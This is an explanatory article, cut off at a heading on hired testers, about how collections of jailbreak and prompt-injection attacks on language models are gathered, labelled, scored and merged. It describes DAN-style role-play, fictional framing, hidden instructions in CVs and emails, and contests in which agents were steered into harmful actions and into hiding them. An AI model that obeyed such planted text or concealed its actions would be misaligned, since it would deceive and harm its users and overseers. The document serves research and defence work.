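# Collections of adversarial prompts against language models: how they are compiled, classified, scored and shared

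## What a catalogue of attacks contains and what it is used for

A catalogue of attacks is an organised collection of material for making a language model do what its developer meant to prevent. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Academics, AI companies and hobbyists compile these catalogues, and two of the largest public ones each hold more than 440,000 entries. Some catalogues contain questions that a model ought to refuse, some contain wording that people have used to disguise those questions, and some contain software that generates new disguises. The phrase "tested on a jailbreak dataset" can refer to any of these.

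### Why a chat model refuses, and what it means to get round a refusal

Developers teach a model to decline requests in later training, because learning to predict text does not produce that behaviour. According to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, earlier ChatGPT models learned to judge the prompt and then either comply in full or refuse. GPT-5's training judged the answer instead. It penalised answers that broke OpenAI's safety policies, more heavily for worse breaches, and rewarded the remaining answers for being helpful. GPT-5 can therefore offer general guidance while leaving out the dangerous specifics. This makes the results of attacks harder to record, because a response may now fall between a full answer and a refusal.

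Developers also add safeguards outside the model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safety classifiers, AI systems that run alongside the model and block dangerous uses in cybersecurity. OpenAI added classifiers that monitor GPT-5.6 models on sensitive subjects and can intervene. The term "target model" covers the model, its filters, its system prompt (standing instructions the developer puts before the conversation) and the sampling settings that control how random its word choices are, because an attacker faces all of these together.

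Models learn to refuse through safety training, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces hand-written attacks to two weaknesses in that training. Safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the training that gave the model its abilities, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form and still not refuse it. It can also conflict with other things the model has learned, such as following the user's instructions. An attack gets round a refusal when it obtains the substance of an answer that the model would otherwise have withheld. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows a model refusing a dangerous question, then answering it in detail when a jailbreak prompt is added.

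### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. Suppose a company has trained its model never to give away the ending of a detective novel. A user could get the ending by asking for a bedtime story in which the culprit confesses.

In a prompt injection, a model treats text from an untrusted source as instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose software asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The attack comes from the CV rather than from the recruiter, who is the user. It can work because a model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, with no enforced boundary between them.

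Usage is looser than these definitions. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI security, complained of constantly seeing "prompt injection" used for jailbreaking, and Shen and colleagues list prompt injection as one of the strategies found inside jailbreak prompts. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) draw the line differently in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in security research). They say a jailbreak must defeat the model's own safety training, while an injection must override instructions from an application or its user. By their definition, a customer who talks a shop's support bot into recommending a competitor has carried out an injection, even though the customer is the user. The same attack can meet both definitions.

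This matters in practice when someone merges collections. Damianakis and Psounis left out collections of plain harmful requests, which contain no trusted instruction to override. They still found that 20 of the 24 attack templates from Agent-SafetyBench, a source they had included, were jailbreaks. It is better to record who wrote the attacking text and whose rule it was meant to break than to rely on either label.

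The practice of collecting attacks is older than chatbots. Around 2013 researchers found that changes to an image too small for people to notice could make an image classifier mislabel it. Later work applied the idea to text classifiers, and some of today's automated attacks on language models are based on that work. Developers then began paying people to attack their systems. In 2022 Anthropic published a large set of conversations in which hired workers tried to get harmful responses from its models. The term "prompt injection" dates from the same year. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, users started trading jailbreak prompts on Reddit, Discord and dedicated websites, some of which have since gone offline. Academic groups then published shared sets of test requests and software that attacks models automatically.

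### Four kinds of catalogue

Out of that history came four sorts of collection, all of which people call attack datasets.

A set of base requests contains harmful requests in plain words, before anyone has disguised them. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) contains 100, spread over ten categories of misuse. Each row gives a short name for the behaviour, the request, the opening words of a compliant answer, the category and the source. The opening words are for attack software, some of which searches for text that makes the model begin its response with them. Without an attack method, such a set tests only whether a model refuses people who ask openly.

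A set of attack prompts holds text that someone sent, or meant to send, to a model. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) assembled JailbreakDB from 48 sources in their survey, *SoK*. It contains 445,752 attack prompts. It also contains plain base requests, which are marked in a separate column, and anyone who overlooks that column will average disguised and undisguised requests together. PICorpus, by Damianakis and Psounis, merges twenty public datasets into 444,498 distinct attack instructions. Much of it comes from public competitions, and only about 2% of the distinct submissions to two of those competitions achieved their objective, so the number of prompts in a collection is a poor guide to the number of working attacks.

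A library of attack methods contains procedures that turn a user's base request into an attack prompt, sometimes by querying the target model repeatedly and revising the text based on its responses. Hong and colleagues' library implements 20 methods, four of which need access to the target model's internals. A library can generate new attacks on models built after the library was written. The same method can vary in strength with its setup. When Hong and colleagues tested one method that relies on a second "assistant" model, the share of outputs judged harmful ranged from 27% to 61% depending on which assistant they chose.

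A transcript contains the prompt and response from one run of an attack, and usually a verdict. Hong and colleagues released 166,200 transcripts from 1,662 combinations of model, attack and defence, each run on the same 100 requests. Later researchers can use the stored responses to check or replace the verdicts without paying to query the models again. Many transcripts are never made public. Damianakis and Psounis note that the raw logs of Gandalf, a prompt-injection game run by the security company Lakera, contain over 40 million submissions and remain private.

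### The anatomy of an entry

The detective-novel model can supply a harmless example of a complete entry. The company, its model and the novel are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Base request | Who stole the teapot in *The Missing Teapot*? |
| Attack prompt | The exact text sent (here, the base request rewritten as a bedtime story) |
| Source | Volunteer tester, writing for this collection |
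| Date of test | 14 May 2026 |
| Target model and version | Larkspur 2, build of 2 May 2026, through the developer's programming interface |
| Settings | No system prompt, no outside filter, temperature 0, limit of 300 tokens |
| Response | Full text of a short story in which the gardener confesses |
| Verdict | Success; one human judge; rule: the response names the real thief |
| Technique label | Fictional framing |
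| Attempts | 1 |

Temperature controls randomness in the output, and a token is a word or fragment of a word. A catalogue should record the settings for both because changing them can change the response to the same prompt. The version and date matter even more for models that a company runs on its own servers, since the company can change the model at any time. Hong and colleagues therefore treat results on hosted models as measurements at a particular moment, not as fixed properties of the model.

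Public catalogues differ in which of these fields they include. JailbreakDB has columns for the system prompt, the user's prompt, the source, the use of a disguise and "jailbreak". A 1 in the "jailbreak" column marks an attempt, whether or not it worked. The table has no columns for a target model, a response or a verdict. The records of Chao and colleagues are much fuller and include a count of attempts. Their sample entry shows 30 queries to the target, with the first success on the fifth.

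The technique label is the hardest field to reuse from another catalogue. Damianakis and Psounis surveyed more than twenty public datasets and found that they shared no standard set of attack categories. When they labelled thousands of prompts, the median template from the benchmarks combined three techniques, so the field needs to allow several labels per prompt.

### From one entry to an attack success rate

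Suppose the tester has ten base requests, each asking for the culprit in a different novel. When the tester sends them unchanged, the model refuses nine and answers one, so the baseline is 10%.

Next the tester applies an attack method, rewriting each of the ten base requests as a bedtime story to produce ten attack prompts. The tester sends each prompt once and stores the response. The model refuses five and answers the other five with stories. In four of these, the real culprit confesses. The fifth is lively but names the wrong person.

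A judge now compares each response with the base request behind it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write this as a function J(R; P), which returns 1 if response R counts as a success with respect to base request P, and 0 otherwise. The choice of P matters in the example. All five stories satisfy the attack prompt, which asked for a story, but only four answer the question that the developer wanted the model to refuse. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the sum of the verdicts divided by the number of base requests:

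ASR = (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 10 = 4/10 = 40%

This figure is a one-shot rate, because each base request got one attempt and one response, and it is 30 percentage points above the baseline. If the judge had counted every non-refusal as a success, the same ten responses would have given a rate of 50%. With so few requests, changing a single verdict moves the result by ten points. Researchers disagree about what an ASR measures even when it is this simple to calculate, but nobody can interpret one without knowing the base requests, the rule for attempts and the rule for success.

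### Three uses, with different demands

The oldest use of a catalogue is to show that a weakness exists. Chouldechova and colleagues describe red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults, as traditionally a source of qualitative information about what goes wrong and how. One successful attack is enough for this purpose if the entry records how to repeat it and which rule the model broke. The second condition causes disputes. SecurityWeek reported that the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5 and published screenshots as evidence. Anthropic replied that coaxing a model past its conversational refusals was a familiar limitation, and that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons development. The two sides were applying different success criteria, so more screenshots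 would not have settled the dispute.

Training or testing a defence requires many attacks of different kinds. Chao and colleagues published their attack prompts partly so that developers could train models to resist them. Failed attacks are also somewhat useful, because a filter should recognise clumsy injections as well as clever ones. The collection also needs harmless prompts, because a defence that blocks everything would score perfectly on attacks alone. Hong and colleagues tested a crude output filter on six models and found that the average attack success rate fell from 26.5% to 2.7%, but accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions dropped by 60.6 percentage points. They advise testing defences on attack prompts drawn as evenly as possible from the different sources, so that one huge source does not determine the result.

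Stored prompts are also limited as a test of defences because an attacker who knows about a defence will adjust to it, which is called an adaptive attack. Chao and colleagues point out that replaying attacks made for an undefended model gives only a lower bound on the worst-case attack success rate (ASR). A new filter that stops every prompt in a catalogue may still fail against adaptive attacks.

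Measuring how safe a model is places the strictest demands on a catalogue, because people will compare the resulting scores. The base requests must represent a wider population of harmful requests that the tester can describe, and every model must be tested on them under the same conditions. To compare attacks, Hong and colleagues recommend applying each method to the same undisguised requests. Prompts gathered from competitions and forums lack this control, and Damianakis and Psounis say they do not intend PICorpus as a fixed leaderboard.

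Companies now publish measurements of this kind when they release a model. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported both how often the model responded harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refused benign ones. Such test sets become less useful as models improve. OpenAI moved to harder conversations, modelled on difficult cases from real use of its products, after its models scored so well on its standard tests that there was little room left to measure further progress.

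## Collecting prompts that people have already shared online

The easiest way to build a collection is to copy attack prompts that people have already posted online. These prompts show what users try when nobody has set them a task. But other people decided what to post, how to tag it and what to delete, so the compiler sees only what is left.

The best-documented example is JailbreakHub, which Shen and colleagues built from prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023.

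### How JailbreakHub found its prompts

Shen and colleagues collected prompts from 14 sources. They ranked subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) by the number of posts containing "ChatGPT" and chose r/ChatGPT, r/ChatGPTPromptGenius and r/ChatGPTJailbreak. For Discord, a chat platform divided into servers that people join by invitation, they searched a directory of servers for the same keyword, inspected the 20 largest results and kept six that had channels for collecting prompts. They also used three websites: AIPRM, a browser extension that supplies ready-made ChatGPT prompts; FlowGPT, where users upload and tag prompts; and JailbreakChat, which collected only jailbreaks and let users vote on them. The other two sources were open datasets.

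They identified jailbreaks mostly by the labels users had attached. On r/ChatGPT and r/ChatGPTPromptGenius, they treated posts tagged "Jailbreak" or "Bypass & Personas" as candidates, and they used similar tags on Discord and FlowGPT. On AIPRM, they looked for the word "jailbreak" in the title, description or prompt. They included everything from r/ChatGPTJailbreak and JailbreakChat. The two open datasets, which held 216 prompts between them, were the only sources where they identified jailbreaks by reading the prompts, and they found two there.

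The researchers then had to separate each prompt from the surrounding text. Many users share prompts in a standard layout, such as a table, so the researchers wrote search patterns to extract them. Because many other users don't follow the layout, the researchers also reviewed the extracted prompts by hand.

| Platform | Sources | Posts collected | Prompts extracted | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
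| Reddit | 3 | 168,687 | 1,055 | 425 |
| Discord | 6 | 1,246 | 1,106 | 469 |
| Websites | 3 | not given | 12,763 | 509 |
| Open datasets | 2 | not given | 216 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 169,933 | 15,140 | 1,405 |

Jailbreaks make up 9.3% of the prompts, but that percentage depends on the mix of sources and doesn't measure the share of jailbreaks among all the prompts people post. The researchers took only posts with a jailbreak tag from r/ChatGPT, so all 176 prompts from there are jailbreaks. AIPRM and FlowGPT supplied 89% of the ordinary prompts.

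Users can mislabel their own posts, so Shen and colleagues ran a check. They drew 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts at random, and three people judged each one. The judges' agreement came to a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925. This statistic measures agreement among several judges after allowing for the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed share of pairs of judgements that agree, and P_e is the share expected to agree by chance. Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. If the judges labelled about half the sample as jailbreaks, P_e is about 0.5, and a kappa of 0.925 means about 96% of the pairs agreed.

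That is high, but it measures whether the three judges agreed with one another. Estimating how many prompts users had mislabelled would require knowing how often the judges agreed with the original tags. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) called JailbreakHub's labels inaccurate and relabelled its jailbreaks by hand before using them. The two findings are compatible, since judges can agree with one another that a user chose the wrong tag.

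### Who posts jailbreaks, and where

The jailbreaks were posted by 803 user accounts, not counting those on JailbreakChat, for which the study lists no accounts. Of these, 632 posted only one jailbreak, and Shen and colleagues concluded that most contributors were amateurs. Another 28 accounts kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days and posted an average of nine each, together about 18% of the collection. The most active account, on Discord, shared 36 jailbreaks across three servers over 250 days and moved on from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

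The paper also grouped the jailbreaks by wording. It compared every pair using Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. It linked pairs whose similarity exceeded 0.5, then used an algorithm to find tightly linked groups. This produced 131 groups of prompts, which the paper calls "jailbreak communities".

About nine in ten of these groups contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, the small groups came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while groups of more than nine prompts came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that users copy and adapt a prompt once it proves effective, and that the rest soon disappear. This is plausible, though people may also copy a famous prompt after it has stopped working.

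One of the largest groups grew from the original "Do Anything Now" prompt, or DAN, which asks the model to play an AI that has no rules. It appeared on r/ChatGPTPromptGenius on 8 January 2023, reached other subreddits and Discord about a month later, and stopped spreading after October. Groups typically started on Reddit or Discord, as this one did, and reached websites 23 days later on average.

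Up to August 2023, Reddit and Discord together accounted for at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks, but from September, websites accounted for more than 75%. The authors attribute this to users starting to package a jailbreak with a model and offer the pair on a website as a service. Their list of sources may have exaggerated the change, because three of the six Discord servers supplied no prompts dated after September 2023, and the data would have missed anyone who had left them for a new server.

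### Votes, chat logs and interviews

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, searched many of the same places but filtered what they found. Their 448 jailbreak prompts came from FlowGPT, JailbreakChat, Reddit, Discord and GitHub, a site for sharing code. Their crawler skipped prompts with negative votes because they reasoned that users vote down what does not work. They copied some prompts by hand from screenshots, which an automatic text search would miss. They then checked the collection manually and removed duplicates, but deliberately kept the many versions of famous prompts such as DAN.

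Even after this filtering, most of the prompts were weak, so a tag and a positive vote are poor evidence that a prompt works. The researchers combined the prompts with harmful questions, sent each combination five times to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or PaLM-2, and had people label the responses. They counted anything short of a refusal as a success, including answers with no useful information. By this generous rule, the average success rate was between 20% and 29%, depending on the type of prompt. Only four of the 448 prompts averaged above 50% across all three models and also drew reasonably informative answers.

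Forums hold prompts that someone thought worth showing to others. Chat logs also contain attempts that nobody meant to publish. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used two public collections of real conversations with chatbots, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, whose users had no instructions to attack anything. The researchers narrowed them down in stages:

1. They took conversations with a single user message in which OpenAI's moderation software had flagged either the message or the response.
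2. They sent each message to Tulu2-7B, a model with light safety training, and kept those that drew a harmful response according to a classifier called Llama Guard. The aim was to discard plain requests, which the model should refuse. About 16,850 messages remained.
3. They read about 200 of these and wrote definitions of 35 tactics.
4. They gave the definitions to GPT-4, which separated the base request in each message from the tactics around it and proposed new tactics where none of the 35 fitted.
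5. They grouped tactics whose definitions were close in meaning.

GPT-4 found 105,438 uses of tactics in the chat logs, which grouping reduced to 5,688 distinct tactics. The researchers ran the same procedure on 666 ready-made DAN-type templates, got only 510 distinct tactics, and concluded that chat logs are the richer source. But they had 25 times as many messages from the logs, and a larger sample usually contains more distinct tactics, so equal samples would make the comparison fairer. The templates averaged slightly more tactics per prompt, at 6.6 against 6.3.

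Forums and logs don't record why someone wrote a prompt or what they tried before it. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) asked 28 people such questions in December 2022 and January 2023, in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release. They approached the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others (snowball sampling). They also invited interviewees to attack a model while sharing their screen, because people often can't describe a skill without using it.

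The interviews produced about 27 hours of video. The researchers labelled passages in the transcripts without a fixed scheme, which gave 265 labels, and then sorted these into broader categories. This approach, called grounded theory, builds an account of an activity from what participants say about it. The researchers stopped recruiting when further interviews added little new. The results include a list of 35 techniques but cannot show how common any of them is, and the researchers mostly declined to count.

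Interviewees said they were motivated by curiosity, fun and, for some, concern about harm. All said they meant no harm, though Inie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess to a crime. The method also favoured well-connected people. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and four agreed. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a later survey of chatbot users, helps check for this bias because it also reached people who never post about jailbreaking. Women made up 26% of those who had jailbroken a chatbot, against 42% of the whole sample, so jailbreakers in general seem to be disproportionately male. The survey's three reasons for jailbreaking, including entertainment, were about equally common.

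### What these routes miss

Prompts shared in private groups are the hardest gap in a collection to measure. Shen and colleagues found a family of prompts that took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the Discord comments, users asked one another to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid notice. The researchers could see this only because they had joined the Discord servers involved.

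Specialists who report attacks directly to a company leave even less public record of them. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 jailbreaks, most of them from specialists at the UK and US AI safety institutes or from outsiders who reported flaws through Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Nineteen of the 28 disguised the request and the answer with a cipher. In the forum collection of Yu and colleagues, by contrast, 359 of the 448 prompts asked the model to play a character or imitate another AI. The difference is partly due to the passage of time and partly because Yu and colleagues studied only prompts that read as natural language. Even so, testing a filter only on forum prompts would cover few of the attacks that these specialists used.

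Collections lose failed attacks at almost every stage. People seldom post them, other users downvote them, and the *WildTeaming* filter discards any message that failed against a weakly protected model. Yu and colleagues built software that repeatedly revised 766 failed prompts, and got harmful content with 729 of them. A catalogue without failures therefore omits many attacks that need only a little more work, and it doesn't show how many attempts each success took.

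Forum posts selected by English tags such as "jailbreak" and "bypass" are mostly in English, because people who post in another language may also tag in it. The same problem is harder to see in prompts collected from chat logs. A message has to pass through moderation software, a small model and a classifier, and if any of them handles a language badly, attacks in that language are lost even though nobody decided to exclude them.

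Because posts get deleted, two people who run the same search a year apart will get different collections, and the second person cannot tell what is missing. A compiler should save the full text and date of each post when collecting it, because the link may soon stop working.

### Counting the same prompt twice

People adapt jailbreaks that they like, so any scraped collection contains many near-copies of the popular ones. Suppose a compiler finds ten prompts for getting Larkspur 2, the invented detective-novel model, to name the teapot thief. Seven are versions of one prompt that asks the model to play a narrator who keeps no secrets, with a different name for the narrator each time. The other three use a bedtime story, a translation exercise and a claim to be doing research. When the compiler tries all ten, only the seven narrator prompts work.

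| | Counting every entry | Counting near-copies once |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the collection | 10 | 4 |
| Share that uses a narrator | 7/10 = 70% | 1/4 = 25% |
| Share that works | 7/10 = 70% | 1/4 = 25% |

If the developer blocks the narrator trick, the share of prompts that work falls by 70 percentage points on one count and by 25 on the other, even though the fix is the same.

Deleting exact duplicates would not help here, because all seven texts differ. Yu and colleagues had the same problem in their data, where many DAN variants differed only in the name of the imaginary AI and performed about equally well. Changing that name in their most effective prompt barely affected its results.

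There is no standard for how similar two prompts must be to count as near-copies. JailbreakHub's measure compares spelling, so it would catch a changed name but miss a translation. Other researchers convert texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, which can catch a paraphrase but may also merge two attacks that differ in an important detail. Many forum prompts are templates with a blank for the user's request, and two copies of a short template can look quite different once people have filled them in. It is therefore better to separate the template from the request before comparing prompts. It is also better to give near-copies a shared group number than to delete them, because the number of copies is a rough measure of popularity.

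Totals that combine several sources may also include duplicates. JailbreakHub's total of 803 accounts is lower than the 838 its sources add up to, so an account active in several places counts once. Its total for jailbreaks equals the sum of its sources, so a prompt posted on both Reddit and FlowGPT counts twice unless copies across platforms had already been removed.

Merging collections adds to the duplicates. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) combined JailbreakHub's 1,405 jailbreaks with 78 from *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023). According to Inie and colleagues, those 78 came from JailbreakChat, and JailbreakHub already contains 79 prompts from that site, collected over much the same months, so the two sets probably overlap almost completely. The extra copies would be a small part of the total, but if one copy is in a detector's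 training data and another is in its test data, the test score partly reflects prompts the detector was trained on.

Such overlaps are harder to trace in the larger merged catalogues. Hong and colleagues kept a source label for each entry in JailbreakDB, but the label may name an earlier compilation or an attack method instead of the place where the prompt first appeared.

### Newer collections, and the sources that remain

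*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct successor to JailbreakHub. The researchers monitored Reddit, Discord, GitHub, X and security forums from January to May 2025. Their software searched for 127 terms and passed promising posts to a language model, which judged their relevance. This reduces the dependence on users' tags, but on Reddit the software favoured heavily discussed threads, so the bias towards popular prompts remained. The search produced 352 candidates, of which 312 had a usable format, and removing near-copies left 198. Discord supplied 43% of the final set, Reddit 31%, GitHub 18% and the forums 8%.

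The paper also describes a daily stream of 2.1 million posts that filters reduce to 2,800 unique vulnerabilities. That is hard to reconcile with those totals, because it is many times what the paper reports for the whole five months. The 198 are the ones the researchers tested. They rewrote each in 71 ways and sent the results to nine commercial models, and only 2% of the tests produced harmful content.

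Other recent work has mostly reused old prompts. Piet and colleagues published their set of 3,900 jailbreaks in 2025, but all of it dates from February to December 2023. For part of the set, they simulated daily traffic by sampling JailbreakChat prompts at random, weighted by popularity, so the 3,900 include repeats. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (October 2026) still used jailbreak templates from two snapshots of JailbreakHub's data. Some of those prompts were by then more than three years old, and most of those that Shen and colleagues retested had stopped working reliably on ChatGPT by November 2023.

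People who plant prompt injections want a model to read them and have no reason to post them on a forum, so researchers have to look for them elsewhere. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched web pages, using part of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Processing that part took about four weeks on 50 parallel workers. Pages that nothing links to may never enter the archive, so the researchers added two other sources of web data.

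Several of JailbreakHub's sources are no longer available. JailbreakChat stopped adding prompts after May 2023, and copies survive in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak in December 2025, when it had more than 229,000 users. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that the ban notice cited a rule that usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit. However, The Star (2025), relaying an investigation by WIRED, reported that users of a subreddit that Reddit has since banned, apparently the same one, had been trading prompts for making bikini deepfakes of real women.

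X announced new terms, effective from 15 January 2026, that forbid jailbreaking and prompt injection meant to override safety controls. PiunikaWeb also reported that GitHub was removing repositories. Gasmi and colleagues could still collect from Reddit, Discord and GitHub in the first half of 2025, but anyone repeating their search would now find less on Reddit. According to PiunikaWeb, many of the displaced Reddit users went to Discord, where a researcher needs an invitation to read their posts.

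## Producing new attacks: competitions, hired testers and software

Scraping finds only attacks that people chose to post. To get others, a compiler can hold a competition, hire people to attack a model, or run software that writes attacks. A competition can collect hundreds of thousands of attempts for the price of a few prizes, and a program can label many of them as they arrive, but players submit whatever scores points. Hired testers usually cost more per attack, but the client can direct them to subjects and languages that players would ignore. Software costs little to rerun, but much of what it writes is a variation on methods that people had already found.

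### Competitions

In HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition, players attacked simple applications such as a translation bot. Each application had fixed instructions with a gap for the player's text, and the player had to make the model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023) explain in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* that they chose these goals because a program could check them and nobody had to produce anything harmful. But the data don't show whether the wording that overrode an application's instructions would also make a model answer a dangerous question.

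More than 2,800 people took part in HackAPrompt. They could practise in an online playground, which recorded 560,161 attempts, and enter finished prompts on a leaderboard, which recorded 41,596. About 7.7% of the playground attempts succeeded, against 83% of the leaderboard entries, presumably because players entered prompts they had already seen work. A success rate from HackAPrompt is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it comes from the playground or the leaderboard data.

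Each successful prompt earned points by this formula:

score = m × d × (100,000 − length in tokens)

The difficulty d ranged from 1 to 10. The organisers took points off for length because they wanted attacks short enough to get past a limit on input size. They set m to 2 for ChatGPT, which they had found harder to beat, and to 1 for the other two models, GPT-3 and FlanT5-XXL.

The doubled score for ChatGPT mattered more than the penalty for length. ChatGPT often printed the required phrase and then kept writing, which counted as a failure. One team found that thousands of tokens of padding left the model no room to continue. Under the formula, a 500-token success against GPT-3 at difficulty 3 earns 298,500 points, while a 4,000-token success against ChatGPT earns 576,000. (The paper's worked example uses 10,000 in place of 100,000, but the longer prompt still scores higher, at 36,000 to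 28,500.) The rule was meant to produce short prompts but also produced some very long ones, so the typical length of an injection in this data partly reflects the scoring rule.

Prizes also affected which models people attacked. The organisers expected GPT-3 to be the most popular target, but it drew only 10% of the playground attempts. They attribute the popularity of the other two models to the bonus for attacking ChatGPT and a separate $2,000 prize for FlanT5-XXL.

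*Tensor Trust* (2023) describes an online game in which players wrote both the attacks and the defences. Each player protected an account with an access code and a set of instructions to a model. Other players tried to make the model say "access granted" or give away the code, and the game used a simple text comparison to check whether they had succeeded. Because players wrote the defences, the organisers had a steady supply of new targets.

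The game's design also encouraged players to copy attacks. According to *What Victims Take Away* (2026), it showed players the text and outcome of every attack on their accounts, partly so that they could repair their defences, and its designers expected players to reuse the attacks that worked. How often an attack appears in the data may therefore depend on how many victims saw it. Defenders also chose their own models, and 78% of attacks on other players targeted GPT-3.5 Turbo.

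#### LLMail-Inject

In the LLMail-Inject competition, which ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, players wrote emails to a simulated assistant that could read a user's inbox and send messages. A winning email had to reach the assistant, get past a defence, and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports 461,640 submissions from 839 people. Less than 1% of first-phase submissions met every condition (about 3,000 of 370,724).

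The records are unusually well labelled. Each one identifies the target model, the defence, the team and the time, and marks separately which conditions the email met. In the first phase, about 21,400 emails failed because they set off a detector, even though they made the assistant send exactly the message the attack required. That is seven times the number that succeeded outright. A single column for success or failure would have grouped these strong attacks with emails that had no effect.

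The organisers divided the competition into sub-levels, each with its own combination of model, defence and inbox. A team's points for solving one were:

points = max(0.75, 0.95^r) × 0.85^n

Here r is the number of teams that solved the sub-level earlier, and n is the number that have solved it so far. The first team to solve a sub-level gets 0.85 while it is the only one, but its score falls to 0.20 once ten teams have solved it. This gave teams a reason to work on the hardest defences.

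The organisers did not penalise failed attempts. They did not penalise repeats either, because the models' randomness meant the same email could fail once and then succeed. Only 208,095 of the submissions, or 45%, were distinct. Some were not attacks at all, since players also sent ordinary text to see how a defence would react. A language model that labelled prompts from the first phase marked 9,452 as containing no injection and 23,911 as unclear.

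For the second phase, the organisers added a blocklist that rejected successful attacks from the first phase and close paraphrases of them. This is a direct way to make people write new attacks, but it reliably blocks only the kind of paraphrase that the organisers' software generated when they built the list. It also didn't widen the goal, and nearly all the attacks try to make an assistant send an email, so the collection varies far more in wording than in purpose.

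#### Gray Swan's Arena

The security company Gray Swan runs public contests on a website called the Arena. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, in which players attacked 22 models working as agents, able to use tools and take actions. The 44 scenarios included leaking private records and making forbidden purchases. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 succeeded. An AI system judged the entries first, and experts from the UK and US government AI institutes ruled on difficult appeals.

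The $171,800 in prizes rewarded the total number of successes, speed, and being the first to break a model. Paying for the number of successes gives players a reason to reuse prompts that work. Suppose the developer of Larkspur 2 holds a contest over ten detective novels and pays for each culprit a player extracts. A player with one good bedtime-story template can insert each title in turn and collect ten payments. If the developer pays only for new methods, it will get fewer successes and more variety, but somebody has to decide which methods count as new.

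Players reused attacks in the same way in a later Arena contest, a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). They hid instructions in an email, file or web page that an agent would read, and had to make the agent do something harmful without the agent revealing it in its final reply. One player contributed 63 nearly identical attacks, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The organisers removed only exact duplicates for each pairing of model and scenario, so all 63 remain in the total. The 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the collection mostly reflects their habits.

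A larger set of attacks can even be harmful if it mostly repeats one attack. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training on more prompt-injection attacks left agents easier to hijack.

| Contest | What counted as a success | Attempts | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, playground | Model prints a set phrase or hidden key | 560,161 | 43,295 | 7.7% |
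| LLMail-Inject, first phase | Assistant sends the right email and no defence detects the attack | 370,724 | about 3,000 | 0.8% |
| Arena, agents, 2025 | Agent breaks a stated policy | about 1,800,000 | about 62,000 | 3.4% |
| Arena, hidden instructions | Agent takes a harmful action, usually while concealing it | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% |

The organisers counted different things, so these shares do not rank the contests by difficulty. In the last contest, for example, players read the response to an attack before deciding whether to ask for a verdict. They asked for one on only 67,634 of the attempts, and the other three-quarters count as failures though nobody judged them.

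The success labels also need checking before anyone reuses the attacks. Schulhoff and colleagues found at least 6,000 prompts that worked only some of the time. Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of winning attacks on the same models, and many failed. The organisers of the 2025 agent contest applied a stricter judge before selecting 4,700 attacks for a benchmark.

Competitions cost little in prize money. Prizes came to about $0.90 per successful playground attempt in HackAPrompt, $2.80 per success in the 2025 agent contest and $4.60 in the later one. The full cost is higher because someone must also build the scenarios, pay for the models' responses and settle disputes. One method may account for dozens of successes, so the cost per distinct method is higher still.

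Rules about tools also affect the kind of attacks a competition collects. Some HackAPrompt teams built software to test prompts in bulk and shorten them. A 2026 contest on Huntr, with $15,000 in prizes, required players to type every attack by hand and banned anyone who used automation. Allowing software will probably yield more polished attacks, while banning it gives a better idea of what a person can do unaided.

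### Hired testers and commissioned work

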